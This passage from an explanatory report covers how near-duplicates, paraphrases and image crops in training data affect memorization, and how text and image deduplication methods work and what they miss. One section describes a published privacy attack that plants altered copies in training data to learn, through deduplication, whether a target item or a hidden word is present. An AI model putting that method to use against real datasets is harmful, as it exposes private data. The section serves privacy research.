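As before, η is the step size. The product g₁ · g₂ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so training on the copy makes the original more probable. When the product is near zero, training on the copy has almost no effect on the original's probability.

Kazdan and colleagues made several altered versions of each of 1,000 web texts by replacing 5% of the characters, dropping 5% of the words, capitalizing every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. In weaker models, several kinds of altered text had gradients no closer to the original's than those of an unrelated English text, because superficial features such as language and capitalization dominated. In more capable models, the altered versions' gradients were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated texts were. They conclude that a translation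 acts increasingly like an exact duplicate as models improve.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. Two independent reports about the same footbridge would probably also have more similar gradients than a footbridge report and a football report. A fairer test would compare a translation with other texts on the same subject, to separate learning about the topic from learning about the article. Kazdan and colleagues also could not afford to train a large model on translations or paraphrases. They instead trained models of up to 344 million weights on exact repeats, and they acknowledge that large models may respond differently to real rewordings.

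The two studies therefore leave open how much meaning matters in the largest models. Cooper and colleagues point out that it is hard to design a measure of similar meaning that detects memorization without counting what a model has worked out from general knowledge. This difficulty is partly why researchers usually count only copies with nearly the same tokens.

### Adding up the copies

The values of ρ allow a rough estimate of how much different copies contribute together. The following sum is an illustration that assumes the effects of separate copies add up, which the experiments did not test for a mixture like this one.

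Suppose a training corpus contains 64 copies of a news item of about 75 words, roughly the length of a canary. Four are exact, 20 have a tenth of their tokens changed, and 40 are paraphrases.

| Kind of copy | Number | ρ | Equivalent in exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A tenth of the tokens changed | 20 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Paraphrase | 40 | 0.13 to 0.34 | 5.2 to 13.6 |
| Total | 64 | | 21.2 to 29.6 |

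Together, the copies have the effect of about 21 to 30 exact copies. If the developer deletes the four exact ones, the rest still have the effect of 17.2 to 25.6 exact copies, or 81 to 86% of the total. A search for exact matches would not find these remaining copies.

This deletion could affect extraction even less. Under the logarithmic rule from the GPT-Neo measurements, the drop in the share of extractable passages would be only 6 to 9% as large as the drop from a tenfold cut in copies.

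The paraphrases are the least certain part of the sum, because GPT-4o's rewordings kept nearly three quarters of the original tokens and a journalist retelling a story might keep far fewer. Even if the paraphrases contributed nothing, deleting the exact copies would still leave 12 of 16 equivalents, or 75%.

A more serious uncertainty is that Shilov and colleagues always planted one exact copy with the altered ones, so their ρ measures what altered copies add when the model also sees the original. In this example the developer removes every exact copy, and the altered ones might strengthen the model's memory less on their own.

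### What reworded copies teach

The tests behind ρ measure how well a model predicts the original tokens, so a model could learn every fact in a paraphrase and still score poorly. Other researchers have therefore studied whether models learn a text's content from reworded versions.

Wei and colleagues did this with biographies of invented people, which included details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. They trained the main *Hubble* models on word-for-word repeats of each biography. For two further models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, they used GPT-4.1 mini to write a different version for each repetition and a program to check that every detail was still there.

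They then removed one detail from an original biography and had the models choose the missing detail from a list. The 8-billion-weight model trained on exact copies was right every time. The one trained on paraphrases was right 89% of the time, although it had never seen the original wording.

When the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies repeated many times. Varied wording seems to make a fact easier to retrieve outside its original sentence. The advantage depended on the model's size and the type of question. The 1-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases could not produce the details without a list to choose from.

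The paraphrases had to keep names, dates and email addresses exactly, so some of this learning may depend on shared tokens. The same two models were also trained on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but they did no better than guessing on the originals. This may reflect weak models more than a limit on what models can learn from paraphrases. A *Hubble* model of the larger size, trained on the same corpus without any planted text, scored 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

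Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FICTIONALQA*, separated memory of wording from memory of facts in another way. They used GPT-4o to invent events, write a structured fact sheet about each, and turn every fact sheet into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. They then trained models of up to 8 billion weights on either the fact sheets or the documents, mixed with ordinary web text.

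The models quickly memorized the fact sheets almost word for word, but the fact sheets did the least to improve the models' answers to questions about the events. The varied documents helped more. There were fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models saw each fact sheet more often, which weakens this result. It is also weakened because models trained on the documents improved on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from learning the documents' style and how much from learning facts.

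*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for single facts. Training a model longer on one repeated statement kept its recall high but did not consistently improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 varied prompts about the fact narrowed the accuracy gap from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points, even though none of the prompts showed the fact in use.

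The best evidence on larger models comes from *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). Lee, Huang and colleagues trained models of 1 billion to 32 billion weights on 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all published too late to be in the models' original training data. One group of models was trained on repeated copies of each document, and another on the document in rotation with nine paraphrases. Other groups were trained on explanatory texts based on the document: a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Every group was trained on the same number of tokens about the documents.

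In one version of the experiment, the researchers resumed training a 7-billion-weight model under conditions close to its original training. They tested how well it answered multiple-choice questions about the documents, and measured the log-probability it gave to important words and phrases from them. A log-probability closer to zero means the model found the text more probable.

| Additional training text | Log-probability of phrases | Multiple-choice accuracy |
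|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% |
| Original | −10.00 | 37.2% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% |
| Original, paraphrases and explanatory texts | −9.56 | 40.3% |
| Explanatory texts only | −11.99 | 42.3% |

The model that was never trained on the documents themselves answered questions about them best. It was worse than the others at predicting the documents' phrases, but it still improved about two thirds as much as a model trained on repeated copies of the originals. Replacing most of the exact copies with paraphrases barely affected either measure.

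This result is consistent with the low ρ for paraphrases because the two experiments measured different abilities. Shilov and colleagues tested every token of a passage. Lee and colleagues tested short phrases that answer a question, such as a technical term, which a paraphrase often keeps even when it changes the rest of the sentence. Their results show that a model can learn a document's content and some of its vocabulary from reworded texts, but not that it could recite the document after reading only those texts.

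Explanatory texts also helped larger models more, with little benefit for the 1-billion-weight model and increasing gains for models with 7 billion weights or more. Paraphrases were less dependable, since they helped only when the training batches were small.

The five slightly altered copies matter more than the seven retellings for the model's memory of the newspaper's prose. But the model may learn the accusation against the council clerk as effectively from the retellings as from the article. A developer could therefore delete all 21 complete or nearly complete copies of the text and still leave the model able to name the clerk.

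## How many copies are in web training data, and which does deduplication miss?

Raw training data usually contains far more copies of a popular work than there are web pages carrying it, because developers collect many of those pages repeatedly. Most developers therefore deduplicate the data before training. This removes most exact copies but often misses excerpts and lightly edited versions, and by design it normally leaves at least one copy of each work.

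### Where the copies come from

Much web training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of separate web snapshots. A page that stays online can appear in dozens of them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports significant overlap between snapshots, because the crawler had revisited pages that had not changed.

*RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition on German university websites, using 26 crawls from 2012 to 2025. Of the 786 million texts collected from web pages, only 111 million were distinct, and the other 86% were exact repeats. PDF files lasted longer than web pages, with 58% of distinct PDF texts appearing in more than one crawl, compared with 32% of the web page texts. At ten snapshots per page, the 40 pages with the footbridge article would become 400 records in the raw data.

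News agencies also create copies by supplying the same story to many outlets. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found news text that began "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one place and "(AP)" in another but was otherwise identical. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), deduplication removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian web corpus as near-duplicates but only 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler, a difference the researchers attribute to the way Armenian news sites work. Library collections contain duplicates too. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, mentions scans that Google had uploaded three times and newspaper issues with several catalogue numbers.

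Developers add more copies when they build datasets from other datasets. Idahl and colleagues found a likely match for 11% of their German web pages and 18% of their German PDFs in three existing collections of German text. A developer who combined their collection with those three would introduce duplicates even if each collection had no duplicates of its own.

*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model of the same name, lists ordinary Common Crawl pages among the model's training data, along with FineMath, a set of mathematical pages that another team had selected from Common Crawl. The Olmo developers then had a different model rewrite the best FineMath pages for a later stage of training. A popular page about algebra could therefore reach Olmo 3 through Common Crawl, through FineMath, and as a rewritten version.

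Developers now commonly use models to rewrite web pages because they are running short of good web text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) calls rewrites "now a standard ingredient of pretraining corpora". *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a model to turn Common Crawl pages into clear, Wikipedia-like prose or into questions and answers. Rewriting real pages seems to work better than inventing text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that every rephrasing method it tested did better than a dataset that a model had written from scratch.

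Some of these rewrites are designed to stay close to the source. *RePro* (2025) trained a rewriting model with rewards for keeping the original's meaning and structure without making it much longer. Developers may also train on several versions of the same text. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) trained on 10 billion tokens of Portuguese text and about 30 billion tokens of rewrites in four styles.

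A rewrite can add a work to the training data even if the developer rejected the original page. In the best data mixes of *Recycling the Web* (2025), about 18% of the selected documents appeared both as the original and as a rewrite. The other rewrites came from pages that the quality filter would normally have excluded. A publisher who searched such a dataset for one of these excluded pages would not find it, even though the dataset contained a paraphrase of it.

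### How many copies there are

Lee and colleagues made the best-known early count of duplicates, in four datasets that were standard in 2021. They counted documents that nearly matched another document and passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once.

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
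| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

C4 and RealNews still contained duplicates after their creators had tried to remove them. The RealNews check compared only the first 100 characters of each article, so it missed copies with a different opening line. In C4, most groups of near-duplicates were pairs, but one group contained 250,933 documents. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations occurred 61,036 times.

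Newer datasets are much larger and start with more repetition. After filtering out spam, documents of unsuitable length and other languages, the Olmo developers had 38.7 billion web documents left, 67% of which were exact copies.

The SlimPajama corpus contains 627 billion tokens, after document-level deduplication removed almost half of its parent dataset. Shilov and colleagues still found over 700,000 sequences in it that each occurred at least 1,000 times.

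They then chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and searched for altered versions. Comparing every pair of sequences in the corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scanned a random 5% of it and scaled up the result. On average, a chosen sequence had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 token edits, in addition to its 1,000 exact ones. Within 50 edits, the total passed 25,000.

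Together, the altered copies nearest to the original probably affect memorization more than the exact copies do. At distances of up to 14, each altered copy had between 0.6 and 1 times the effect of an exact one (ρ), so 4,000 altered copies would have the effect of at least 2,400 exact ones, if their effects add up.

These figures don't describe a typical news article, because Shilov and colleagues deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences and many of the altered copies come from templates. For example, one series of Wikipedia articles about French communes varies only in the name and a few details. The count shows that near-duplicates can survive deduplication in large numbers, but a newspaper can't tell from it how many copies of its own article remain.

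### Finding identical text

The simplest deduplication method computes a hash of each document, a short number that depends on its text, and keeps one document for each hash. This is fast, but it misses copies that differ in any way. *CMASS* (2026) describes two groups of duplicates in the web corpus ClimbMix that had the same visible text but stayed separate because of a single whitespace character.

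Lee and colleagues also searched for identical passages inside otherwise different documents. They used a suffix array, which works as follows:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. For every position in the sequence, take the text from there to the end. This is called a suffix.
3. Sort the suffixes alphabetically. Suffixes that begin with the same words are now next to each other.
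4. Go through the sorted list once and look for neighbours whose first 50 tokens or more are the same.
5. Remove the repeated passage from one of the two places.

For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The neighbours "ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana", so those three letters occur twice in the word. The program needs to store only the starting position of each suffix, which makes the method practical for large datasets.

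A suffix array can find the footbridge article inside a repost, even when menus and advertisements surround it, but only if 50 consecutive tokens are unchanged.

### Finding similar documents

To find documents that are similar but not identical, developers usually use MinHash, a method from 1997 that quickly picks out the pairs worth comparing. The 12.8 billion documents left after Olmo 3's exact deduplication would form about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which is far too many to compare one by one.

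MinHash treats each document as the set of n-grams it contains. If A and B are the sets for two documents, their Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical documents have a similarity of 1, and documents with no n-gram in common have a similarity of 0.

The method estimates J(A, B) without comparing the full sets. It hashes every n-gram in a document to a random-looking number and keeps only the smallest. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to belong to any n-gram in A ∪ B. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that n-gram is in both of them, so the probability of a match is J(A, B). Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of minimums, called its signature.

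A step called banding then cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers in at least one band agree. If their similarity is s, a given band agrees with probability sʳ, so every band fails with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the probability that two documents match in at least one band is about 0.9996 at a similarity of 0.8, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.006 at 0.2. Computers can find these matches by sorting documents into buckets, without examining most dissimilar pairs.

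The next table applies the formula to settings from several projects, including *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which searched for duplicates across several datasets at once.

| Settings | Chance at s = 0.2 | At s = 0.5 | At s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 (the example above) | 0.6% | 47% | 99.96% |
| 73 bands of 7 (*CMASS*) | 0.09% | 44% | over 99.99% |
| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | under 0.01% | 3% | 77% |
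| 14 bands of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | under 0.01% | 5% | 92% |
| 26 bands of 11 (*Olmo 3*) | under 0.01% | 1% | 90% |
| 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | under 0.01% | 0.04% | 99.5% |

Many projects then check the candidates more carefully. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8. They calculated this by dividing the number of token edits by the length of the longer document and subtracting the result from 1. The program then groups connected duplicates and keeps one document from each group.

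### Copies that get through

Jaccard similarity compares whole documents, so even a complete copy can fail the test if enough other text surrounds it. Suppose two pages both contain the 900 words of the footbridge article, plus a combined total of e words that they don't share, such as menus, comments and links. Their similarity is roughly 900 / (900 + e), which falls below 0.8 once e exceeds 225, and a long comment section under one copy would add that many words.

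Excerpts are much harder to catch with MinHash. Suppose a web page contains 180 words of the 900-word article. Every n-gram on that page is also in the article, so the similarity is about 180/900 = 0.2. With 20 bands of 5, MinHash would have about a 1 in 160 chance of flagging this pair, and a threshold of 0.8 would then reject it. Any added commentary would lower the similarity further. A suffix array can find an excerpt of this length, but not a quotation of one short sentence.

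*Wieszcz-XIX* provides a rare measurement of what deduplication misses, using a Polish corpus. MinHash removed only 418 of the corpus's 298,102 documents, or about 0.14%. The researchers then checked how much of each document in a sample of 2,944 also occurred in the training text, and for about 6% of them it was at least half.

Small changes spread through a text can defeat both methods. Suppose a website changes every 20th word of the footbridge article. A 13-gram stays intact only if it avoids all the changed words, and out of every 20 possible starting points, 7 give an intact 13-gram. The share of intact 13-grams is therefore 0.35. Each version also has the other 0.65 in its own form, so the similarity is:

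J = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 + 0.65) ≈ 0.21

SlimPajama's creators used 13-grams and a similarity threshold of 0.8, so their method would keep this copy. Suffix-array deduplication with a 50-token minimum would keep it too, because the longest unchanged run is 19 words, which is well under 50 tokens in ordinary English.

Yet 95% of the words are the same, so the edit-similarity check would score the pair at about 0.95 and accept it as a duplicate. But MinHash would almost never select the pair for that check. Shorter n-grams help only partly. With 5-grams, the n-gram similarity rises to 0.6, and Olmo 3's settings would select the pair about 9% of the time. The model would still learn a great deal from such a copy, since a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced has about 60% of the effect of an exact copy on memorization.

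### Comparing meanings

Paraphrases and translations have too few n-grams in common with the original for either method. Semantic deduplication tries to catch them by comparing meanings. An embedding model, which is a neural network trained for this purpose, converts each document into a vector, or list of numbers. Documents with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If the program scales every vector x and y to length 1, their cosine similarity is:

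sim(x, y) = x · y

The program finds each document's nearest neighbours by this measure and deletes one document from any pair above a chosen threshold. Shilov and colleagues cite experiments in which semantic deduplication made training smaller language models up to 15% more efficient. They suspect that comparing wording more strictly would help more, because wording has a stronger effect on memorization.

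Independent articles about the same event can also have very similar vectors. A low similarity threshold would delete some of them, and a high one would miss many paraphrases.

Semantic near-copies seem to become more common as datasets grow. Kazdan and colleagues computed vectors for 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus, after ordinary deduplication. They measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. Larger samples contain closer neighbours, and up to about a million documents the distances shrank at a steady, predictable rate. Beyond 10 million, they shrank much faster. In the 44 million rewritten documents from *Recycling the Web*, the faster shrinkage began at about a tenth of that sample size.

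Some of these neighbours may be independent texts, but the measurements suggest that a web corpus can still contain a lot of material with nearly the same content after the usual deduplication.

### What deduplication achieves

Deduplication greatly reduces how often a model repeats its training data. Lee and colleagues trained one language model on the original C4 dataset, one on C4 with near-duplicates removed using MinHash, and one on C4 with repeated 50-token passages removed. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The researchers then measured the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data.

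| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After deduplication, the models copied roughly a tenth as much training text and predicted new text about as well as before. This is strong evidence for deduplication in general, but weaker evidence about any particular article, because the figures combine all kinds of copied text, and Lee and colleagues describe much of the memorized text they saw as relatively innocuous.

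Lee and colleagues found that deduplicating C4 reduced the effect of duplicates on memorization but did not eliminate it. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training document and compared its continuation with the real one. The model trained on the original dataset reproduced the continuation more than 40% of the time for documents that had duplicates in C4. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still copied documents that originally had duplicates more often than documents that were always unique. They conclude that removing memorization entirely may require stricter deduplication.

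Shilov and colleagues used the SlimPajama count to estimate how many altered copies of a chosen sequence the 50-token rule would miss because they contain no 50-token run from it. About 2,500 copies per sequence would remain within a distance of 20, and 6,000 within a distance of 30. Real deduplication might remove somewhat more, since a copy could also match other text in the corpus.

### What developers do now

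Recent open projects differ in how widely they search for duplicates. *K2-V2* (2025) describes removing near-duplicates across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and several curated sources together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar search across all of Beam's training data, using exact hashing, MinHash and then an edit distance check. The Beam developers accepted deleting some documents by mistake in order to catch as many copies as possible.

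Olmo 3's developers removed exact copies across their entire web collection, but they split the remaining documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. It could not compare two near-duplicates in different parts. If documents go into the parts at random, the expected number of parts that contain at least one of n near-duplicates is:

32 × (1 − (31/32)ⁿ)

MinHash keeps one copy in each of the 32 parts of the data. On average, 4.7 of 5 near-duplicates would survive, as would about 15 of 20, but only 32 of 1,000. This method therefore removes most copies of spam and cookie notices, but few copies of a work that appears in only a handful of altered versions. A later stage removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, but it also ran separately on more than 50 parts, so it would miss repeats that fell in different parts.

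Some projects deliberately keep copies from different crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains why its developers deduplicated each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately. They had first deduplicated all the snapshots together, which left 31 billion tokens of one snapshot from 2013. A model trained on those tokens did worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens drawn from the text that deduplication had removed from that snapshot, probably because good pages stay online and reappear in other snapshots, so the text found only in an old one tends to be poor. Because FineWeb deduplicates each snapshot separately, a page that stayed online for years can appear in the data once for every snapshot that includes it.

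Other developers remove copies and then put repetition back. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and gives it a weight based on the size of the group. Developers can use these weights to show the model widely copied texts more often. The weight is capped for very large groups because they are usually spam or standard notices. The Olmo developers chose what to repeat by estimated quality, and the web pages rated highest could appear up to seven times in training. Either approach could undo much of the effect of deduplication on a well-written investigation with many reposts.

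Deduplication also determines which copy of a work remains. Olmo 3's MinHash stage kept the copy with the latest crawl date, and K2-V2's developers preferred curated sources and then newer documents. The remaining copy of the footbridge article could easily be a repost rather than the newspaper's own page. A search for the newspaper's address would then find nothing, even though the data still contained the full text. Idahl and colleagues avoid this problem for exact copies by recording every address where they found a text.

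### The price of stricter rules

A developer could catch more copies by lowering the similarity threshold or by searching for shorter identical passages. Shilov and colleagues considered a 20-token rule, but it would still miss thousands of altered copies per sequence at distances of 20 to 50, where ρ is at least 0.2. Comparing texts by edit distance would catch more of these but takes far more computation.

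Stricter rules also delete useful text. The articles about French communes are nearly identical, so a low similarity threshold would treat most of them as copies, even though each contains facts about a different place. Removing short repeated passages can leave the rest of a document incoherent. Lee and colleagues point out that attributions often repeat across documents. Deduplication might remove only the attribution, so that a model learns the content without learning who wrote it.

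Developers have little reason to accept these losses for the sake of one newspaper. They deduplicate mainly to train more efficiently, and the FineWeb results show that removing more copies doesn't always produce a better model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that training data still contains near-duplicates, reworded templates and redundant pages even after aggressive deduplication.

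### How deduplication can leak information

An attacker can also use deduplication to learn what was in a dataset, because whether a document stays in the data depends on whether something similar is there too. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures.

Some deduplication programs delete every copy of a duplicated item, which can let an attacker learn whether a certain picture is in the training data. Suppose the picture shows a ship. The attacker adds a copy labeled "frog". If the picture was already in the data, the program deletes both copies, and the model never learns the wrong label. If it wasn't, the added copy stays, and the model learns to label the ship a frog. The attacker can find out which happened by having the trained model classify the picture.

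With this kind of deduplication, the attack identified 98% of the pictures that had been in the data, while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of those that had not. Without deduplication, the best attack in the comparison identified 6.3% at the same error rate. When the program kept one picture from each group of exact duplicates, the figure was 41%, because the program sometimes kept the planted copy.

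Some deduplication programs also match near-duplicates and keep one copy from each group. To attack these programs, Debenedetti and colleagues planted eight altered copies of a target, each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate but too different from the other seven to count as theirs. If the target was in the data, it linked all eight into one group, and the program deleted nearly all of them. This attack identified 90% of targets. The researchers also designed a version for text, which can reveal a missing word, such as a diagnosis in a medical form, when the attacker knows the rest of the wording.

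These attacks require planting material in the training data, and they work best if the attacker knows how the developer deduplicates. The researchers still recommend deduplication because they consider the privacy risks of leaving duplicates in much greater.

The same dependence between documents can interfere with an honest attempt to remove a work. Suppose deduplication discarded a repost of the footbridge article because the newspaper's own page was in the data. If the developer deletes that page from the raw collection and runs deduplication again, the repost no longer has a duplicate, so it goes into the new training set.

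## Do crops and re-edited versions of an image work the same way?

The footbridge article came with a photograph, and two of the 40 pages carry only a crop of the padlock. As with text, models memorize a picture more readily when the training data contain many copies, and deduplication misses many of the altered ones. But most training pictures come with a caption, which strongly affects whether the model reproduces them. A model can also copy part of a picture and invent the rest.

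### Captioned pictures and noise

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the training program has added to a captioned picture. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give the formula for mixing a picture x with random noise ε:

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

When a is 1, x′ is the clean picture, and when a is 0, it is pure noise. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors for the model, and training reduces the squared error in the model's prediction of the noise, ε. If a picture appears repeatedly with the same caption, the model can lower its error by learning to produce that picture for that caption.

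Training also creates crops. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, was trained on random square crops of pictures that weren't already square.

### Why comparing pixels fails

The obvious way to compare two pictures is to measure how much their pixels differ:

d(x, y) = √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the matching pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, and n is the number of values. Recompression moves an image very little by this measure. Nasr and colleagues found that saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moved it by 0.02 on average, which is still enough to make a search for identical files miss the copy.

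Crops are much harder to match by comparing pixels. If someone trims a photograph of railings by the width of one bar, light pixels line up with dark ones, so the pixel distance between the two versions is large even though they look the same. Resizing causes similar trouble unless the program first brings both pictures to the same size and alignment. A logo or caption changes only the pixels it covers, but it can change those a lot.

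Pixel distance also produces false matches. When Nasr and colleagues searched for outputs within 0.05 of a training picture, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They corrected for this by checking whether the nearest training picture was unusually close compared with the next nearest ones. Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) found in *SolidMark* that the corrected measure still mostly flagged blurry, single-colour pictures.

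### Perceptual hashes and embeddings

A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives a typical recipe:

1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. Use a discrete cosine transform to describe it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. Keep the 64 broadest patterns and find the median of their strengths.
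4. Write 1 for each pattern above the median and 0 for the others.

Two pictures count as duplicates if their 64-bit codes differ in at most two places. Resizing and recompression mostly affect fine detail, so they change the code little. A crop or a mirror image also changes the broad patterns that the code depends on. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open dataset of captioned pictures, reports that flips, crops and replaced backgrounds all weaken the match.

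Developers therefore also compare embeddings, as they do for text. Some use CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which gives pictures of similar things similar embeddings. Others use SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection), a network built to recognize edited copies. The *MONET* developers first removed repeated addresses and matching hashes, then used SSCD to remove another 5.22 million pictures. These had passed the simpler checks and made up more than half of everything removed.

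As with text, the threshold is a compromise between missing copies and producing false matches. At the *MONET* setting, about 90% of the pairs that SSCD flagged in a standard test were real copies. A small crop can fall below the threshold because it lacks most of the original scene. Scanned forms cause the opposite problem, since different documents can match because they share a layout. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, rejected perceptual hashing for this task and combined picture embeddings with the recognized text. Its settings avoided false matches but missed about one duplicate pair in six.

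### What early generators copied

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) searched the two billion captioned web pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. It compared compressed CLIP embeddings and found roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the dataset. A check using the uncompressed embeddings agreed with about 91% of the flagged matches.

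Nasr and colleagues tested whether such duplicates led to copying. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorized picture and compared it with the training data. They confirmed 94 copies by pixel distance and another 13 by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, although 94 and 13 add up to 107.

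Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates, but the search had started from heavily duplicated pictures.

Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. It also reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures, each of which occurred only once. The same search on 10,000 unusual pictures found no copies in Stable Diffusion. Some models can therefore reproduce a picture that occurs only once in their training data, though the two searches covered different numbers of pictures.

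Nasr and colleagues also tested deduplication on CIFAR-10. Their models reproduced 1,280 of its pictures in about a million outputs. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures and retrained, the count fell to 986. That 23% drop is far smaller than the roughly tenfold drop that deduplication produced for text, although the researchers expected a larger effect on web-scale data.

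In more recent experiments, *From Modes to Memories* (2026) deliberately repeated chosen CIFAR-10 pictures between 2 and 800 times in the training data. Pictures that occurred once had a median memorization score of 0.14, about the same as pictures that were not in the training data. For pictures with 8 or more copies, the median was between 1.04 and 1.43. In a model trained without the repeats, the same pictures scored only 0.12 to 0.27, so the repetition caused the difference.

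### The caption as a key

Repetition alone is a poor predictor of copying. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examined groups of at least 250 nearly identical pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied pictures from some of these groups, but only where the captions were also similar.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on small datasets in which some pictures appeared more often than others. When a repeated picture always had the same caption, more repetition led to more copying. When it had 20 different machine-written captions, copying fell as repetition increased. The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one picture from the model's memory, and using many captions for one picture weakens the link between each caption and that picture.

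Copying also depends on the captions. It was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image", higher with captions of six random tokens, and highest when each picture had its own description.

Ordinary text has no equivalent of the caption, because the usual prompt for a memorized passage is its own opening. A model would probably copy the footbridge photograph more after training on 20 reposts with the newspaper's caption than on 20 with captions that bloggers wrote themselves. A tester who doesn't know the training caption could also miss a memorized picture.

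Changing the prompt may stop a model from reproducing a picture without erasing the picture from the model. Kriplani and colleagues gave each training picture a border in a random shade of grey, then showed the model the picture and had it fill in the border. A model that had not memorized the picture could match the shade only by luck. Four methods of altering prompts, which had reduced copying by 4 to 16% on an earlier measure, changed the number of correct borders by less than 7% in either direction. But this test gives the model the picture itself as a cue, so the prompt matters less.

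The same test shows that pixel-level memory can be sensitive to small edits. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or blurred the picture they showed the model, the number of very accurate borders fell from 68 to between 42 and 62. These counts are small and include lucky matches. They also measure recall from an altered picture, not what the model learns from an altered copy in its training data. None of these experiments measures an equivalent of ρ for pictures, so the effect of one padlock crop remains unknown.

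### Copying part of a picture

The best evidence that altered pictures reinforce each other comes from online shops. A shop may photograph one furnished room and digitally change the carpet to advertise hundreds of colours. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found that image generators reproduce the room and vary the carpet. He calls these copies "template verbatims".

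To detect shop pictures that repeat the same furniture, Webster masked the region that varied and compared only the remaining pixels. Without the mask, these pictures had relatively few duplicates, which explains why deduplication leaves them in the data and the model still trains on the same furniture hundreds of times.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies from the picture's own caption | Exact copies from another caption | Template copies |
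|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster writes that he found no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2, but his table lists four. The last two models received only prompts selected using Stable Diffusion 1, so their totals don't show which model copies least. But in both models with deduplicated data, template copies outnumbered exact ones.

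A crop differs from a template because it moves and enlarges the part it keeps. Webster noticed that pieces of training pictures appeared at new positions in generated ones, so a model may be able to learn the padlock from a crop and place it in another scene.

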